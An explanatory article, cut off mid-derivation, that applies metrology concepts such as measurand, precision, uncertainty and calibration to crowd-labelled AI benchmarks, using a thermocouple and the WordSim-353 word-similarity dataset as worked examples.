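# Human-Annotated AI Benchmarks as Measuring Instruments

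## The terms of metrology and the benchmarks built from human labels

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring a system's answers. A program can check some answers, such as code that must pass a test, but for many items no such check exists. Whether a forum comment is offensive, or whether a chatbot's reply would help the person who asked, depends on how people read it. The benchmark's makers therefore collect labels, ratings or votes from people, often paid online workers (a "crowd"), and a system's score depends on those responses.

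In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) proposed treating benchmarks built from human labels as measuring instruments and describing them in the vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement and its application.

### How a crowd benchmark is made

Suppose a team wants to test how well AI systems judge the offensiveness of online comments. The team first picks the items, say 1,000 comments from a public forum. It writes guidelines that explain what raters should count as offensive, adds a few worked examples, and builds a web page where raters enter a number from 0 to 10. It recruits raters and has five rate each comment. It then aggregates the ratings, usually by averaging the five, or by taking the majority answer where raters choose between options. Finally, it chooses a scoring metric, for instance the correlation between a system's predictions and the average ratings.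 The team publishes a table in which one system scores 0.81 and another 0.84.

Those two numbers are usually reported alone. In 2019 Welty and colleagues called it extremely common for researchers to compare two systems on a crowd-labelled dataset without reporting whether the dataset could detect a difference of that size. Several habits explain this. Aggregation hides disagreement between raters, because anyone who downloads only the averages sees one value per item. Researchers also inherited the idea of a "gold standard". When Snow and others showed in 2008 that crowd workers could produce labels similar to those of trained linguists, they presented the linguists' labels as the truth, though the linguists had never really claimed that status. A dataset tends to become a benchmark because it is the first open one for its task, or the largest, and few people question its quality once it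 is in general use. Researchers working on quality control concentrated on catching careless raters and gave much less attention to the reliability of the finished dataset.

Other sciences have stricter customs. Nobody would use a metre stick to compare the thickness of two sheets of paper, and an engineer who reports a thickness from a micrometer is expected to know the smallest difference it can show and how much its repeated readings vary.

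### The BIPM, the JCGM and their two reference works

Seventeen nations signed the Metre Convention in Paris in 1875, creating the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), the international reference body for metrology. In 1997 the BIPM and six other organisations, including the standards body ISO, formed the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). An eighth member, which represents laboratory accreditation, joined in 2005. One of the committee's two working groups maintains the VIM, currently the JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012), a corrected printing of the third edition. The other maintains the GUM, a set of documents on how to evaluate and state uncertainty, which opens with the JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023). A draft fourth edition of the VIM, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026),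 went to a vote between 21 April and 14 July 2026. The entry numbers below are from the third edition, and many differ in the draft (precision moves from 2.15 to 3.17).

The JCGM assumes that measurement rests on the same basic principles in physics, chemistry, laboratory medicine, biology and engineering, but it does not list psychology. Applying its vocabulary to people's opinions of comments or pictures therefore extends it beyond the fields its drafters had in mind, and some terms fit this use better than others.

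### The terms, on a thermocouple

A thermocouple is an electrical thermometer and, according to the BIPM's *Thermocouple Thermometry* (2021), the most widely used temperature sensor in both industry and science. Two wires of different metals meet at the measuring junction, which the user puts in a hot place, such as a furnace. The other ends sit at a known temperature, often that of melting ice, and copper leads connect them to a voltmeter.

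The **measurand** is the quantity one intends to measure, here the temperature of the furnace. In VIM entry 2.3, the JCGM distinguishes the intended quantity from the one the instrument responds to. Its example is a steel rod whose length at 20 °C is wanted but which is lying in a room at 23 °C, so the user has to correct for the difference. Similarly, a thermocouple responds to the temperature of its own junction, which will be cooler than the furnace if the wires conduct heat away. Psychologists who design tests use the related term "validity" for whether a score represents what it is meant to represent.

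**Principle of measurement.** This is the phenomenon on which the measurement relies (entry 2.4), and the JCGM gives the thermoelectric effect as its own example. The specific phenomenon in a thermocouple is the Seebeck effect. Wherever a wire runs from a hotter place to a cooler one, a voltage develops along it, in proportion to the temperature difference and to a coefficient that depends on the metal. Two different metals develop different voltages over the same drop in temperature, and the voltmeter shows the gap between them. With the far ends held at 0 °C, the relation is

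V = V_AB(t),

where t is the temperature of the measuring junction in degrees Celsius and V_AB is a known function for that pair of metals. The phenomenon need not be physical. Another of the JCGM's examples is the fall in blood glucose in a fasting rabbit, which chemists have used to measure the insulin in a preparation.

**Method and procedure.** A measurement method (entry 2.5) is a broad type of operation, such as reading a thermocouple's voltage against an ice bath. The JCGM defines a measurement procedure (entry 2.6) as a description detailed enough for an operator to carry out the measurement. For the furnace, it would cover the type of wire, the depth of immersion, the waiting time before a reading and the number of readings. It also includes any calculation that leads to the result, such as averaging the readings.

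The **indication** is the value that the instrument gives. The voltmeter in the BIPM's circuit diagram shows 10.761 mV, which is a voltage, although the measurand is a temperature. In VIM entry 4.1, the JCGM allows the indication and the measurand to be different kinds of quantity. For a Type K thermocouple, a common pair of nickel alloys, 10.761 mV corresponds to about 265 °C.

**Precision.** The VIM defines *measurement precision* (entry 2.15) as the closeness of agreement between repeated measurements of the same or similar objects under stated conditions. Metrologists usually express it as a standard deviation, which measures imprecision. Precise measurements can still be wrong, as when a damaged thermocouple repeatedly gives the same incorrect reading. The "precision" that machine-learning researchers report alongside recall is a different quantity, the share of a system's positive answers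 that are right.

**Repeatability and reproducibility.** Both terms refer to measurement precision, but under different conditions. VIM entry 2.21 defines *measurement repeatability* as precision under the conditions listed in entry 2.20, *repeatability condition of measurement*: the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and place, over a short time. If the same technician reads the same thermocouple in the same furnace ten times in ten minutes, the scatter of the readings shows repeatability. Entry 2.25 defines *measurement reproducibility* as precision when the operators, places and measuring systems differ, and the procedures may differ too. The JCGM adds in entry 2.24 that anyone reporting reproducibility should specify which conditions changed and which did not.

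A thermocouple's readings can agree with one another and still be wrong. The voltage arises along the stretch of wire that passes from hot to cold, not at the junction, as users often assume. Bending, contamination and heat alter the metal in places, and the BIPM notes that in highly alloyed wires such as Type K the Seebeck coefficient can vary by several tens of percent. As long as the thermocouple stays in place, the same flawed stretch of wire produces the same error every time, so the readings agree. When the thermocouple is moved to another furnace, where a different stretch of wire lies in the temperature gradient, the voltage changes even though the junction is just as hot.

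When several people contribute to one measurement, "same operators" means that those people should be involved in the same way each time, according to *repeatability condition of measurement*, an entry from IUPAC, the international chemists' union. Five ratings of a comment could count as five measurements by five operators, or as one measurement by a panel of five. In the second case, testing repeatability would require the same panel to rate the comment again.

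**Resolution** (VIM entry 4.14) is the smallest change in the measured quantity that visibly changes the indication. Near 265 °C, a Type K thermocouple's output rises by roughly 0.04 mV per degree, so a voltmeter that displays steps of 0.001 mV can register a change as small as about 0.025 °C. Electrical noise would increase the smallest change it could detect.

**Calibration.** The JCGM describes calibration in entry 2.39 as two steps. To calibrate a thermocouple, a laboratory first exposes it to temperatures known from a standard and records the voltage at each, along with the uncertainties of both the temperatures and the voltages. It then inverts this relation so that a later user can convert a voltage to a temperature. Calibration in this sense does not include altering the instrument to make it read correctly, which is a separate operation called adjustment.

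### Two attitudes to the true value

In VIM entry 2.11, *true quantity value*, the JCGM sets out two main views of what a measurement result should be close to. It does not choose between them in the third edition of the VIM.

Under the Error Approach the measurand has one true value, which in practice nobody can know, and the aim is to get as near to it as possible. The error is the difference,

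error = measured value − true value,

and it has a random and a systematic part. As Piano (2026), in *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty*, explains, random errors scatter the readings and averaging reduces them, while a systematic error pushes every reading the same way and survives any amount of averaging. The difficulty, in the JCGM's account, is that no rule tells the user how to combine the two parts into a total error. Practitioners usually settled for an estimate of its upper limit.

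In the Uncertainty Approach, a measurement justifies only an interval of values that one could reasonably assign to the measurand, so the aim is no longer to approach a single value. Even a perfect instrument could not narrow that interval to a single value, because any definition of a measurand has finite detail. "The temperature of the furnace", for example, does not specify where in the furnace or when. The JCGM calls the remaining spread definitional uncertainty, and no measurement of the measurand can have a smaller uncertainty. The GUM assumes that definitional uncertainty is small enough to ignore, so that the measurand has an "essentially unique" value.

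That assumption is reasonable for a well-specified steel rod but much less so for the offensiveness of a comment, which depends on who reads it and how much of the thread they have read. A rater who answers 2 and a rater who answers 8 may both have followed the guidelines. Under the Error Approach, at least one of them must be wrong. The Uncertainty Approach allows for guidelines that define the quantity too loosely to exclude either answer, which seems to describe many crowd labels better. Welty and colleagues go further and reject the common practice of treating a crowd's average as the true value and computing "accuracy" against it.

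Metrologists disagree about how much their definitions should rely on a true value. The GUM of 1993 defined uncertainty as a parameter that describes the spread of values one could reasonably attribute to the measurand. In its 2023 introduction, the JCGM instead called it "the doubt about the true value of the measurand that remains" after measuring. In *What is measurement uncertainty?*, Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025) object to the change. They belong to the group that maintains the VIM but write for themselves. They argue that the new wording replaces a mathematical quantity with a state of mind, refers to a truth nobody has access to, and covers only measurands with a single value, whereas most everyday measurands have some definitional uncertainty. The last objection is the most serious for human labels because the 2023 wording, read strictly, would leave the uncertainty of an offensiveness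 rating undefined wherever no unique value exists. The VIM's drafters have tried to accommodate both views in the fourth edition by defining error and accuracy relative to a "reference value", which can be a true value but doesn't have to be.

### Type A and Type B evaluation

Whichever view one takes, a measurement result normally consists of a value and its uncertainty. The GUM built on a 1980 recommendation from the BIPM's governing committee, which sorted the ways of evaluating uncertainty into two groups. Type A evaluation uses statistics on repeated readings. Type B evaluation uses any other knowledge, such as a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification or expert judgement. Both yield a standard deviation, so they can be combined.

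For Type A, take n readings x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄. Their standard deviation is

s = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ],

and if the readings are independent the standard uncertainty of their mean is

u = s / √n.

Suppose five readings of the furnace, converted to degrees, are 265.2, 264.8, 265.4, 264.6 and 265.0. The mean is 265.0 °C. The squared differences from the mean add up to 0.40, so s = √(0.40/4) ≈ 0.32 °C, and u ≈ 0.32/√5 ≈ 0.14 °C.

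The Type B part comes from the manufacturer. The BIPM lists a tolerance of ±1.5 °C for the best grade of Type K wire at this temperature. If every value inside that band is equally likely, the matching standard deviation is 1.5/√3 ≈ 0.87 °C. For independent contributions, Piano gives the rule of adding the squares and taking the root:

√(0.14² + 0.87²) ≈ 0.88 °C.

Engineers commonly double this figure to get an interval with roughly 95% confidence, so the result would be 265.0 ± 1.8 °C, leaving aside other sources of uncertainty. Taking a hundred readings instead of five would cut the Type A part to 0.03 °C but leave the total at 0.87 °C. Neither more readings nor the voltmeter's ability to register a change of 0.025 °C reduces the uncertainty from the wire.

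The same arithmetic works for a comment. If five raters give it 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8, the mean is 5.0, s is about 2.5 and the standard uncertainty of the mean is about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. Twenty raters with the same spread would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.6, since halving it takes four times as many people. This assumes that the raters judge independently and are a fair sample of the people whose opinion the benchmark is supposed to capture. If the guidelines mislead all the raters in the same direction, or if the raters all come from one country and the benchmark is meant for the world, hiring more of them reduces s/√n but not the shift they share. That shift needs a Type B estimate, which the team can't get from a manufacturer's table.

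### Two measurements in series

Suppose a laboratory measures the temperatures of twenty oil baths with its thermocouple and writes each result on a card. A technician then tests an unfamiliar thermometer by dipping it into each bath and comparing its reading with the card. If the two disagree, either the thermometer or the card may be wrong. Any error the laboratory made in producing the cards carries over into the technician's assessment of the thermometer.

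A crowd-labelled benchmark has the same structure. People measure the items, and researchers then use the resulting labels to measure the AI system. Welty and colleagues accordingly write out a separate procedure and a separate indication for each, and compare the finished set of labels to the original metre bar, a standard against which other things are judged. For the invented benchmark of offensive comments the two measurements look like this:

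| | Rating the items | Scoring the system |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One comment | One AI system |
| Measurand | How offensive the comment is | How well the system judges offensiveness |
| Procedure | Guidelines, rating page, choice and number of raters, averaging | Choice of comments, instructions to the system, choice of metric |
| Indication | Average rating, such as 5.0 | Correlation with the average ratings, such as 0.84 |

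The table has no row for the principle of measurement. Welty and colleagues judge that crowd benchmarks usually lack such a principle and rely on the intuition that people can do tasks that call for intelligence. The example uses numerical ratings because the JCGM, in VIM entry 2.1, *measurement*, excludes properties that only sort things into kinds. This exclusion is awkward for the many benchmarks whose labels are categories.

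"Repeating the evaluation" can mean repeating either of the two measurements. A researcher who runs the same system again on the same file of labels repeats only the scoring of the system. Close agreement between the two runs shows that the software is stable but gives no information about the raters, whose answers were fixed when the file was made. To learn how far the score depends on the raters, someone has to collect new ratings and state whether the guidelines, the pool of raters and the year were the same as before. In the view of Welty and colleagues, a team that rewrites its guidelines has built a new instrument, even if the comments and the metric stay the same.

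Scatter in the ratings also limits what the system's score can be. Suppose that the comments' long-run average ratings, the ones an enormous panel would produce, have a standard deviation of 2 points across the benchmark, and that each published five-rater average carries the uncertainty of 1.1 points worked out above. A system that predicted the long-run averages perfectly would still correlate with the published labels at only

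2 / √(2² + 1.1²) ≈ 0.87.

With twenty raters per comment, the ceiling rises to about 0.96. A score of 0.84 alone doesn't show whether the system has much left to learn or has nearly reached the limit of the labels, yet a leaderboard presents each score as a fact about the system alone. The BIPM's thermometry experts describe a similar omission in the formula V = V_AB(t). They call it deceptively simple because it relates the voltage only to the temperature of the junction and leaves out the wire and the reference junction, where the largest uncertainties arise.

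In some evaluations, people grade the system's own outputs, which Welty and colleagues call direct evaluation. People still measure items, in this case the system's replies, and researchers still combine the measurements into a score, but the labels cannot be reused because each new system produces new replies. These need fresh ratings, possibly from different people in a different month, so any comparison between an old system and a new one depends on how reproducible the ratings are.

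## WordSim-353 described as a measuring instrument

Welty and colleagues used WordSim-353 as their worked example. It is a list of 353 pairs of English words with people's ratings, from 0 to 10, of how close the two words are in meaning. Researchers tested programs that estimate word similarity by how closely their ranking of the pairs matched the raters' ranking. The list dates from 2002 and is now of historical interest. Welty and colleagues chose it because it was simple and familiar, with more than 1,500 citations by their count, and because its makers had published the instructions and every individual rating. *A Metrological Framework for Evaluating Crowd-powered Instruments* (Paritosh, 2019), presented at a conference on human computation, makes the same proposal, also with WordSim-353 as its only example.

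### Collecting the ratings

The WordSim-353 ratings were collected to test part of a search tool. *Placing Search in Context*, by Finkelstein, Gabrilovich and colleagues, describes a program that used the text around a highlighted word to improve a web search, so that someone who highlighted "jaguar" in an article about motoring would get pages about cars. The program needed a formula for how closely two words are related. The team had one formula that compared how often each word occurred in documents on 27 subjects, and another based on WordNet, an electronic dictionary that files words under more general ones. They judged the formulas by comparing the results with human ratings.

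Resnik had earlier used 30 noun pairs from a 1991 psychology study by Miller and Charles. Finkelstein and colleagues wanted a longer and more varied list. Their WordNet formula reached a 75% correlation with human ratings on the 30 old pairs but only 39% on the longer list. Part of the drop came from 82 pairs in which WordNet lacked at least one of the words, and without those pairs the correlation rose to 47%. Any description of the measurement should therefore include the choice of pairs.

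Welty and colleagues want the makers of every benchmark to publish a measurement procedure, including the guidelines, examples, training material and the page on which raters work. Much of this survives for WordSim-353. *Restore word pair similarity files* (Reichelt, 2024) reproduces the original data and instructions. Raters received a table of word pairs and typed a number beside each, from 0 for words that are "totally unrelated" to 10 for words that are "VERY closely related". They could use fractions such as 7.5 and look up words they didn't know, but the team asked them not to discuss scores with friends, to keep judgements independent. Raters were supposed to give 10 to a word paired with itself and to count opposites as similar.

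Accounts of the number of raters differ. According to *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection* (Gabrilovich, 2002), 13 people rated one set of 153 pairs and 16 people rated a separate set of 200. The data files match this, with 13 columns of scores for the first set and 16 for the second. Welty and colleagues write instead that 13 people rated all 353 pairs and 16 rated only 200 of them, while Finkelstein and colleagues mention 16 people and 350 pairs.

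The combined list joins the two sets, and no pair appears in both. If the second panel tended to give lower numbers than the first, its pairs would rank too low in the combined list, and there are no shared pairs to reveal the error. *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014), a later word-similarity test, divided 999 pairs among ten groups of raters but guarded against this problem by also giving every group the same 20 pairs. On those shared pairs, 32 of the 500 raters averaged more than one point above or below the rest on a scale from 0 to 6, and the team shifted those raters' scores by one point to compensate. Welty and colleagues mention a similar approach in other sciences, where researchers who lack a true value for comparison calibrate several instruments against one another.

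WordSim-353 contains two control items, which Welty and colleagues say were there to "calibrate and test" the raters. One is the pair tiger–tiger. All 13 raters gave it a 10, as the instructions had told them to, so this mainly shows that they had read the instructions. The other is money–cash, which appears twice in the first set. Ten of the 13 raters gave it the same score both times, one went from 8 to 5, and the average barely moved, from 9.15 to 9.08. Nobody used the answers to correct the ratings, so neither item calibrates anything in the metrologist's sense. The repeated pair is a small test of repeatability, with the same people and the same questionnaire, but a weak one, because near-synonyms at the top of the scale are probably the easiest pairs to rate consistently.

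### Scoring a system

WordSim-353 came without any rule for scoring a system. Finkelstein and colleagues reported a "correlation with averaged human scores" without specifying the type, and other researchers later settled on Spearman's rank correlation (ρ). The Association for Computational Linguistics uses this measure on its results page, *WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection (State of the art)*. Welty and colleagues suppose that researchers preferred ranks because programs often produce numbers on a quite different scale from the raters' averages.

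To compute ρ, one ranks the pairs by their average human rating, ranks them again by the system's output, and takes the difference d between the two ranks of each pair. With n pairs and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)].

Here are five pairs from the list with their real average ratings and the outputs of an invented system:

| Pair | Average rating | Human rank | System's output | System's rank | d² |
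|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king–queen | 8.58 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| tiger–cat | 7.35 | 2 | 0.66 | 3 | 1 |
| cup–coffee | 6.58 | 3 | 0.22 | 4 | 1 |
| train–car | 6.31 | 4 | 0.71 | 2 | 4 |
| king–cabbage | 0.23 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. The system loses points because it treats a train and a car as more alike than a cup and coffee.

Welty and colleagues treat the average rating of a pair, such as 6.58, as the indication in the first measurement and ρ as the indication in the second. They note that a team could instead report the average with its standard deviation, all the individual ratings, or a majority vote. The average fits the VIM's definition only if the whole panel counts as the instrument. If each rater is an instrument, the indications are the individual ratings, and averaging them is a later step in the procedure. With the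 thermocouple, a calibration table converts the voltmeter's 10.761 mV into a temperature, whereas researchers take a rating of 6.58 directly as the similarity of cup and coffee. Using ranks at least avoids assuming that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 8 to 9.

Two published values of ρ may be based on slightly different lists of word pairs. Researchers usually drop one sexually explicit pair. R Documentation's *WordSim353* describes a version packaged for statistical software that has 351 pairs, because it leaves out the repeated money–cash entry and the pairing of a word with itself.

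### What counts as a new instrument

Under Welty and colleagues' rule, any change to the guidelines, the rest of the procedure or the principle of measurement makes a new instrument. Their example is priming, the influence of one question on the answer to the next. If some raters see professor–cucumber straight after another pair containing "professor", and others see it after money–laundering, the first group might still have professors in mind and answer differently. Welty and colleagues conclude that different forms of priming change the instrument. The WordSim-353 instructions do not specify an order for the pairs, so someone repeating the work would have to choose one.

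The rule is stricter than the VIM. A thermocouple remains the same thermocouple when a technician reads it under a new procedure, and the VIM's definition of reproducibility explicitly allows procedures to differ. The stricter rule is well justified for human ratings because the raters leave afterwards, and a later team can reuse only the instrument's documents: the list of pairs, the guidelines and the rating page. If the guidelines change too, very little of the original instrument is left, and giving both sets of ratings the same name would suggest that they are interchangeable.

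Taken literally, however, the rule sets no limit on the number of instruments. Many survey designers shuffle questions so that order effects cancel out on average. If every order made a new instrument, a panel of 13 people with shuffled lists would be 13 instruments, and nobody could average their answers. It seems more practical to treat order as a condition of measurement that the procedure should either fix or randomise. The rule also needs to cover more than guidelines. For *WordSim353-cs* (2016), four translators supplied several versions of many pairs, and 25 Czech raters scored all 634 translated pairs under the original instructions. Few people would call the Czech list the same instrument.

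### The missing principle

The principle of measurement, the phenomenon on which a measurement relies, is the hardest term to apply. Welty and colleagues mainly describe how WordSim-353's makers chose the word pairs. By their account, the makers picked a word in WordNet, moved up some number of steps to a more general term, then moved down the same number of steps to another word. They also added some random pairs. The makers expected that words further apart in WordNet would tend to be less similar.

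Parts of the list do look like this. "Tiger" appears with "feline" (average rating 8.00), "carnivore" (7.08), "mammal" (6.85), "animal" (7.00) and "organism" (4.77). But the account can't cover the whole list, since 30 pairs came from Miller and Charles and 82 contained a word that WordNet did not have. More importantly, the way of choosing pairs belongs in the procedure, like deciding which furnaces to visit with a thermocouple, because it is not a phenomenon that makes ratings depend on similarity. The scale from 0 to 10 and the use of many raters to even out personal differences, which Welty and colleagues also list as part of the principle, belong in the procedure too.

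The human labelling in WordSim-353 most plausibly relies on speakers of a language largely sharing a sense of how close two words are, and on that sense being stable enough to show up in numerical ratings. Some evidence for this comes from the 30 pairs from 1991, for which the ratings that Finkelstein and colleagues collected had a 95% correlation with the original ratings. Hill and colleagues make a similar idea a requirement. They say untrained native speakers should be able to rate the property consistently without long instructions, because this ensures that the ratings reflect something real about meaning or the mind.

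That would be a modest principle, but under the VIM, a principle need not be a physical law, as its example of the fasting rabbit shows. Still, chemists could inject known doses of insulin and record the response. Psychologists can similarly raise the volume of a sound in known steps and ask people how loud it seems. But nobody can increase the similarity of two words by a known amount and record how the ratings change.

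This helps explain why Welty and colleagues find that crowd instruments usually lack a principle. Researchers know that people give answers, and often that the answers agree. But they have no account of how the measured property produces those answers, comparable to the function V_AB(t) for a thermocouple, so they can't predict which conditions matter. A thermocouple user knows from theory to check the stretch of wire between hot and cold, while a benchmark designer has to find out by experiment whether the order of questions, the raters' nationality or a rewritten example will shift the results. Welty and colleagues do point to work that might supply a principle, including "soft metrology", the measurement of properties that depend on human perception.

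### Why agreement with the average is not accuracy

Welty and colleagues call "accuracy" computed against an average or majority answer "not metrologically valid". In the VIM's third edition, accuracy means closeness to a true value. Since nobody can know the true value, the VIM does not treat accuracy as a quantity or give it a number. To calculate a number, a researcher has to substitute something else for the true value, and the average of a few ratings is itself a measurement with its own uncertainty.

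The pair precedent–antecedent shows how odd it can be to treat the average rating as the true value. Eight of its 13 raters gave it 7 or more, the other five gave it 5 or less, and the average was 6.04. If 6.04 were the true value, every rater would have been wrong by more than 0.9 points. Some raters may have thought of the grammatical sense of "antecedent" and others of its everyday sense, in which case the average describes neither. Welty and colleagues think tiger–tiger is the only item on the list with a true value. Readers who know Lewis Carroll's poem about cabbages and kings would see even king–cabbage, the lowest-rated pair, as closely related. Welty and colleagues add that hiring experts doesn't remove the difficulty, because studies have found many mistakes in expert labels.

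The objection is mainly to the name and to what people infer from it. Researchers can legitimately count how often a system matches the majority, provided they present the result as agreement with a particular panel and say how uncertain that panel's answer is. The "reference value" in the VIM's draft fourth edition would make this easier to express, but it would not make the average of 13 opinions more certain. The objection is much weaker when an answer can be checked independently, as with a sum or a date.

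### Similarity or relatedness

WordSim-353 also fails to separate similarity from association, a problem that better precision would not have solved. "Cup" and "mug" are similar, while "cup" and "coffee" are merely associated, meaning that they occur together but name very different things. The instructions asked for a "similarity score" on a scale from unrelated to closely related. Hill and colleagues call this ambiguous and find that the raters scored association. Movie–theater has an average of 7.92 and telephone–communication 7.50, although a film is not much like a building. As a result, a system can score lower for getting similarity right, as the invented system in the table above did.

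Agreement among raters does not reveal whether they rated similarity or association. Hill and colleagues found an average rank correlation between two raters of 0.61 for WordSim-353 and 0.67 for their own SimLex-999, whose instructions separate the two ideas. So people agree about equally well whichever they are rating. The 95% correlation with the older ratings is hardly more informative, because those 30 pairs range from near-synonyms, such as gem–jewel, to unrelated words, such as noon–string, and include few associated pairs like cup–coffee that would expose the difference.

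The makers needed to measure relatedness, since a search tool works better if it can link jaguars to cars, and Gabrilovich's page for the dataset describes the task as rating "relatedness". The problem arose when other researchers adopted the list as a test of similarity. Hill and colleagues cite several papers that did so without noticing the difference. The difference matters because a program that compiles a thesaurus needs similarity, while one that sorts articles by topic may do better with association.

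Several groups tried to repair the list. In 2009 Agirre and others had annotators classify the pairs, then used the classifications to divide the list into a similarity set and a relatedness set. In Reichelt's copy, these have 203 and 252 pairs, and both include the unrelated pairs. Some systems did better on one set and some on the other, which suggests that the division reflects a real difference. But Agirre's group kept the old ratings, so in the terms of Welty and colleagues, they changed how systems are scored without measuring the words again. Hill and colleagues object that a system that knows only about association would still do well on the similarity set, because its highly rated pairs are all associated and its low-rated pairs are not. The set leaves out pairs that are associated but dissimilar, which would expose such a system.

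Hill and colleagues collected new ratings, mostly for associated pairs taken from a psychology experiment in which people wrote down the first word that came to mind. In their guidelines, they explain similarity with synonyms such as cup–mug, then give car–tyre and car–crash as examples of words that are related but not similar. Before starting, each rater had to pick the most similar pair from three associated ones, such as bread–butter, bread–toast and stale–bread. Under these guidelines, movie–theater got a low rating. Other researchers have since had crowds re-rate the WordSim-353 pairs, both under the original guidelines and under new ones for judging similarity or whether one word could replace the other.

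### Defining the concept before measuring it

Welty and colleagues recognise that their vocabulary doesn't cover this kind of failure. They recommend checking validity, meaning whether scores represent what they are intended to, and concede that metrology neither mentions nor defines it and that psychologists have developed it further. They perhaps concede slightly too much, because the VIM distinguishes the quantity one intends to measure from the one an instrument responds to. These quantities differ when a rater scores association after being asked for similarity. But the VIM offers little help in deciding what "similarity" should mean.

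Social scientists have worked on that problem for decades, because they measure things like democracy and ideology, whose meaning people dispute. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt a four-level scheme by the political scientists Adcock and Collier and recommend it for evaluating AI. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by a term. The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, which also specifies what to observe. *Measurement instruments* are the means of observing it, such as guidelines, scoring rules and ways of combining answers, most of which would count as procedure under the VIM. The last level is the *measurements* themselves.

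Wallach and colleagues' main example is text that demeans social groups. A team would first choose the groups and a definition, then list observable patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. The measurement would be the number of times these patterns occur in a system's output. The team would settle all this before deciding who should count the patterns, perhaps linguists, members of the groups or crowd workers, and writing guidelines for them. Wallach and colleagues argue that keeping the definition separate lets people without technical training dispute it before it becomes hard to find among the details of an annotation task.

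Applied to the two word tests, the scheme looks like this:

| Level | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Closeness in meaning | Closeness in meaning |
| Systematized concept | None; "similar" and "related" used interchangeably | Nearness to synonymy as opposed to association, conveyed by examples |
| Instruments | Questionnaire, scale from 0 to 10, 13 or 16 raters | Sliders from 0 to 6, check questions, at least 36 raters per pair |
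| Measurement of movie–theater | 7.92 | Low |

Wallach and colleagues find the same gap in much more recent benchmarks. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which test whether language models reproduce stereotypes, give only a general definition of a stereotype, so the crowd workers had to work out the details themselves. Workers might disagree, for example, about whether a true generalisation about a group can be a stereotype. Low agreement would then reflect different understandings of the term as much as careless work.

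Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of evidence for whether a finished instrument is valid, two of which bear directly on WordSim-353. *Convergent validity* means that the results resemble those of trusted instruments for the same concept, and the 95% correlation with Miller and Charles would be evidence of this. *Discriminant validity* means that the results differ from measurements of other concepts. WordSim-353 lacks this as a test of similarity, because its ratings follow association. The remaining kinds range from whether an instrument looks reasonable to the consequences of using it. They all depend on the instrument's purpose, so a team that borrows a benchmark for a new use should check its validity again.

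It is debatable how explicit a definition needs to be. Hill and colleagues deliberately did not define similarity formally, because they thought nouns, verbs and adjectives would each need separate rules, which would make the task harder. Instead, they relied on raters' intuition and checked afterwards that raters had understood. By the standard of Wallach and colleagues, this leaves part of the definition to the raters' intuition. That may be acceptable for everyday words, since the shared intuition of native speakers is arguably what a similarity test is meant to measure. It is harder to defend for stereotypes or demeaning language, where the raters' intuitions may themselves be in dispute.

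Physical scientists did not always settle their concepts before measuring, either. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) recall that early thermometers gave conflicting readings, which led their makers to look for a more reliable liquid, and that attempts to calibrate them led to a better understanding of temperature. Something similar happened on a smaller scale with word similarity, where odd ratings of pairs like cup–coffee helped lead Hill and colleagues to write new guidelines.

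## WordSim-353 collected again and four systems compared on it

WordSim-353 includes every individual rating, so Welty and colleagues could calculate how much the raters disagreed. They also had new crowds rate the same word pairs, built a second questionnaire to estimate the benchmark's resolution, and compared four word-similarity systems on the old and new ratings. They concluded that the benchmark can't distinguish the four systems. Their measurements support several of their warnings but not that conclusion, mainly because they judged the systems by the spread of individual ratings, whereas the published scores depend on averages of 13 or more ratings.

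### Scatter among single ratings

On a typical pair, the raters' scores have a standard deviation of 1.7 points on the 0-to-10 scale. For about two-thirds of the pairs, the standard deviation is between 1.16 and 2.24. Apart from tiger–tiger, king–cabbage has the smallest, because ten of its 13 raters gave it 0 and the other three gave it 1. Precedent–example has the largest, with scores from 1 to 10. The spread has to be small at both ends of the scale, because a pair can average close to 0 or 10 only if nearly everyone gives it an extreme score. Raters could have agreed on middling scores too, but they disagreed most about the pairs in the middle. On this evidence, Welty and colleagues call WordSim-353 a low-precision instrument.

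They summarise its repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of inter-rater reliability. For numerical ratings,

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same pair, and D_e is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the whole dataset. Alpha is 1 if raters agree perfectly and about 0 if they agree no better than chance. For WordSim-353 it is 0.59, just under the 0.6 that Welty and colleagues describe as the usual threshold for publishing data in linguistics. Other word tests do slightly better. In *SuperSim* (2021), a Swedish test, the average rank correlation between two raters is 0.67 for similarity and 0.73 for relatedness, against 0.61 for WordSim-353.

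Alpha differs from precision in the VIM's sense because it also depends on which pairs are in the list. If the makers had replaced the moderately related pairs with near-synonyms and unrelated words, D_e would have grown and alpha would have risen, even if the raters were no more consistent. The standard deviation of 1.7 is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the ratings.

"Repeatability" is also a doubtful name for what alpha measures here, because repeatability requires the operators to stay the same. If each rater is an operator, the 13 ratings come from 13 different operators, and alpha measures how well they agree with one another.

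### The reliability of an average

Researchers normally score systems against the average of all the ratings for an item, which varies much less than a single rating. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that their field adopted averaging but kept reporting the reliability of individual ratings, and so understated the quality of its data. They propose also reporting *k-rater reliability*, which is the agreement, corrected for chance, between two sets of labels in which each label combines the ratings of k people.

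To measure it, they had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rate the 353 pairs under the original guidelines. They did this twice, collecting 13 ratings per pair each time and paying an average of $9.50 an hour. They then drew k ratings per pair at random from each collection, averaged them, and calculated alpha between the two sets of averages. Alpha was 0.574 with one rating per pair and 0.940 with 13.

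A simple model explains the rise. Suppose that rater j's rating of pair i is

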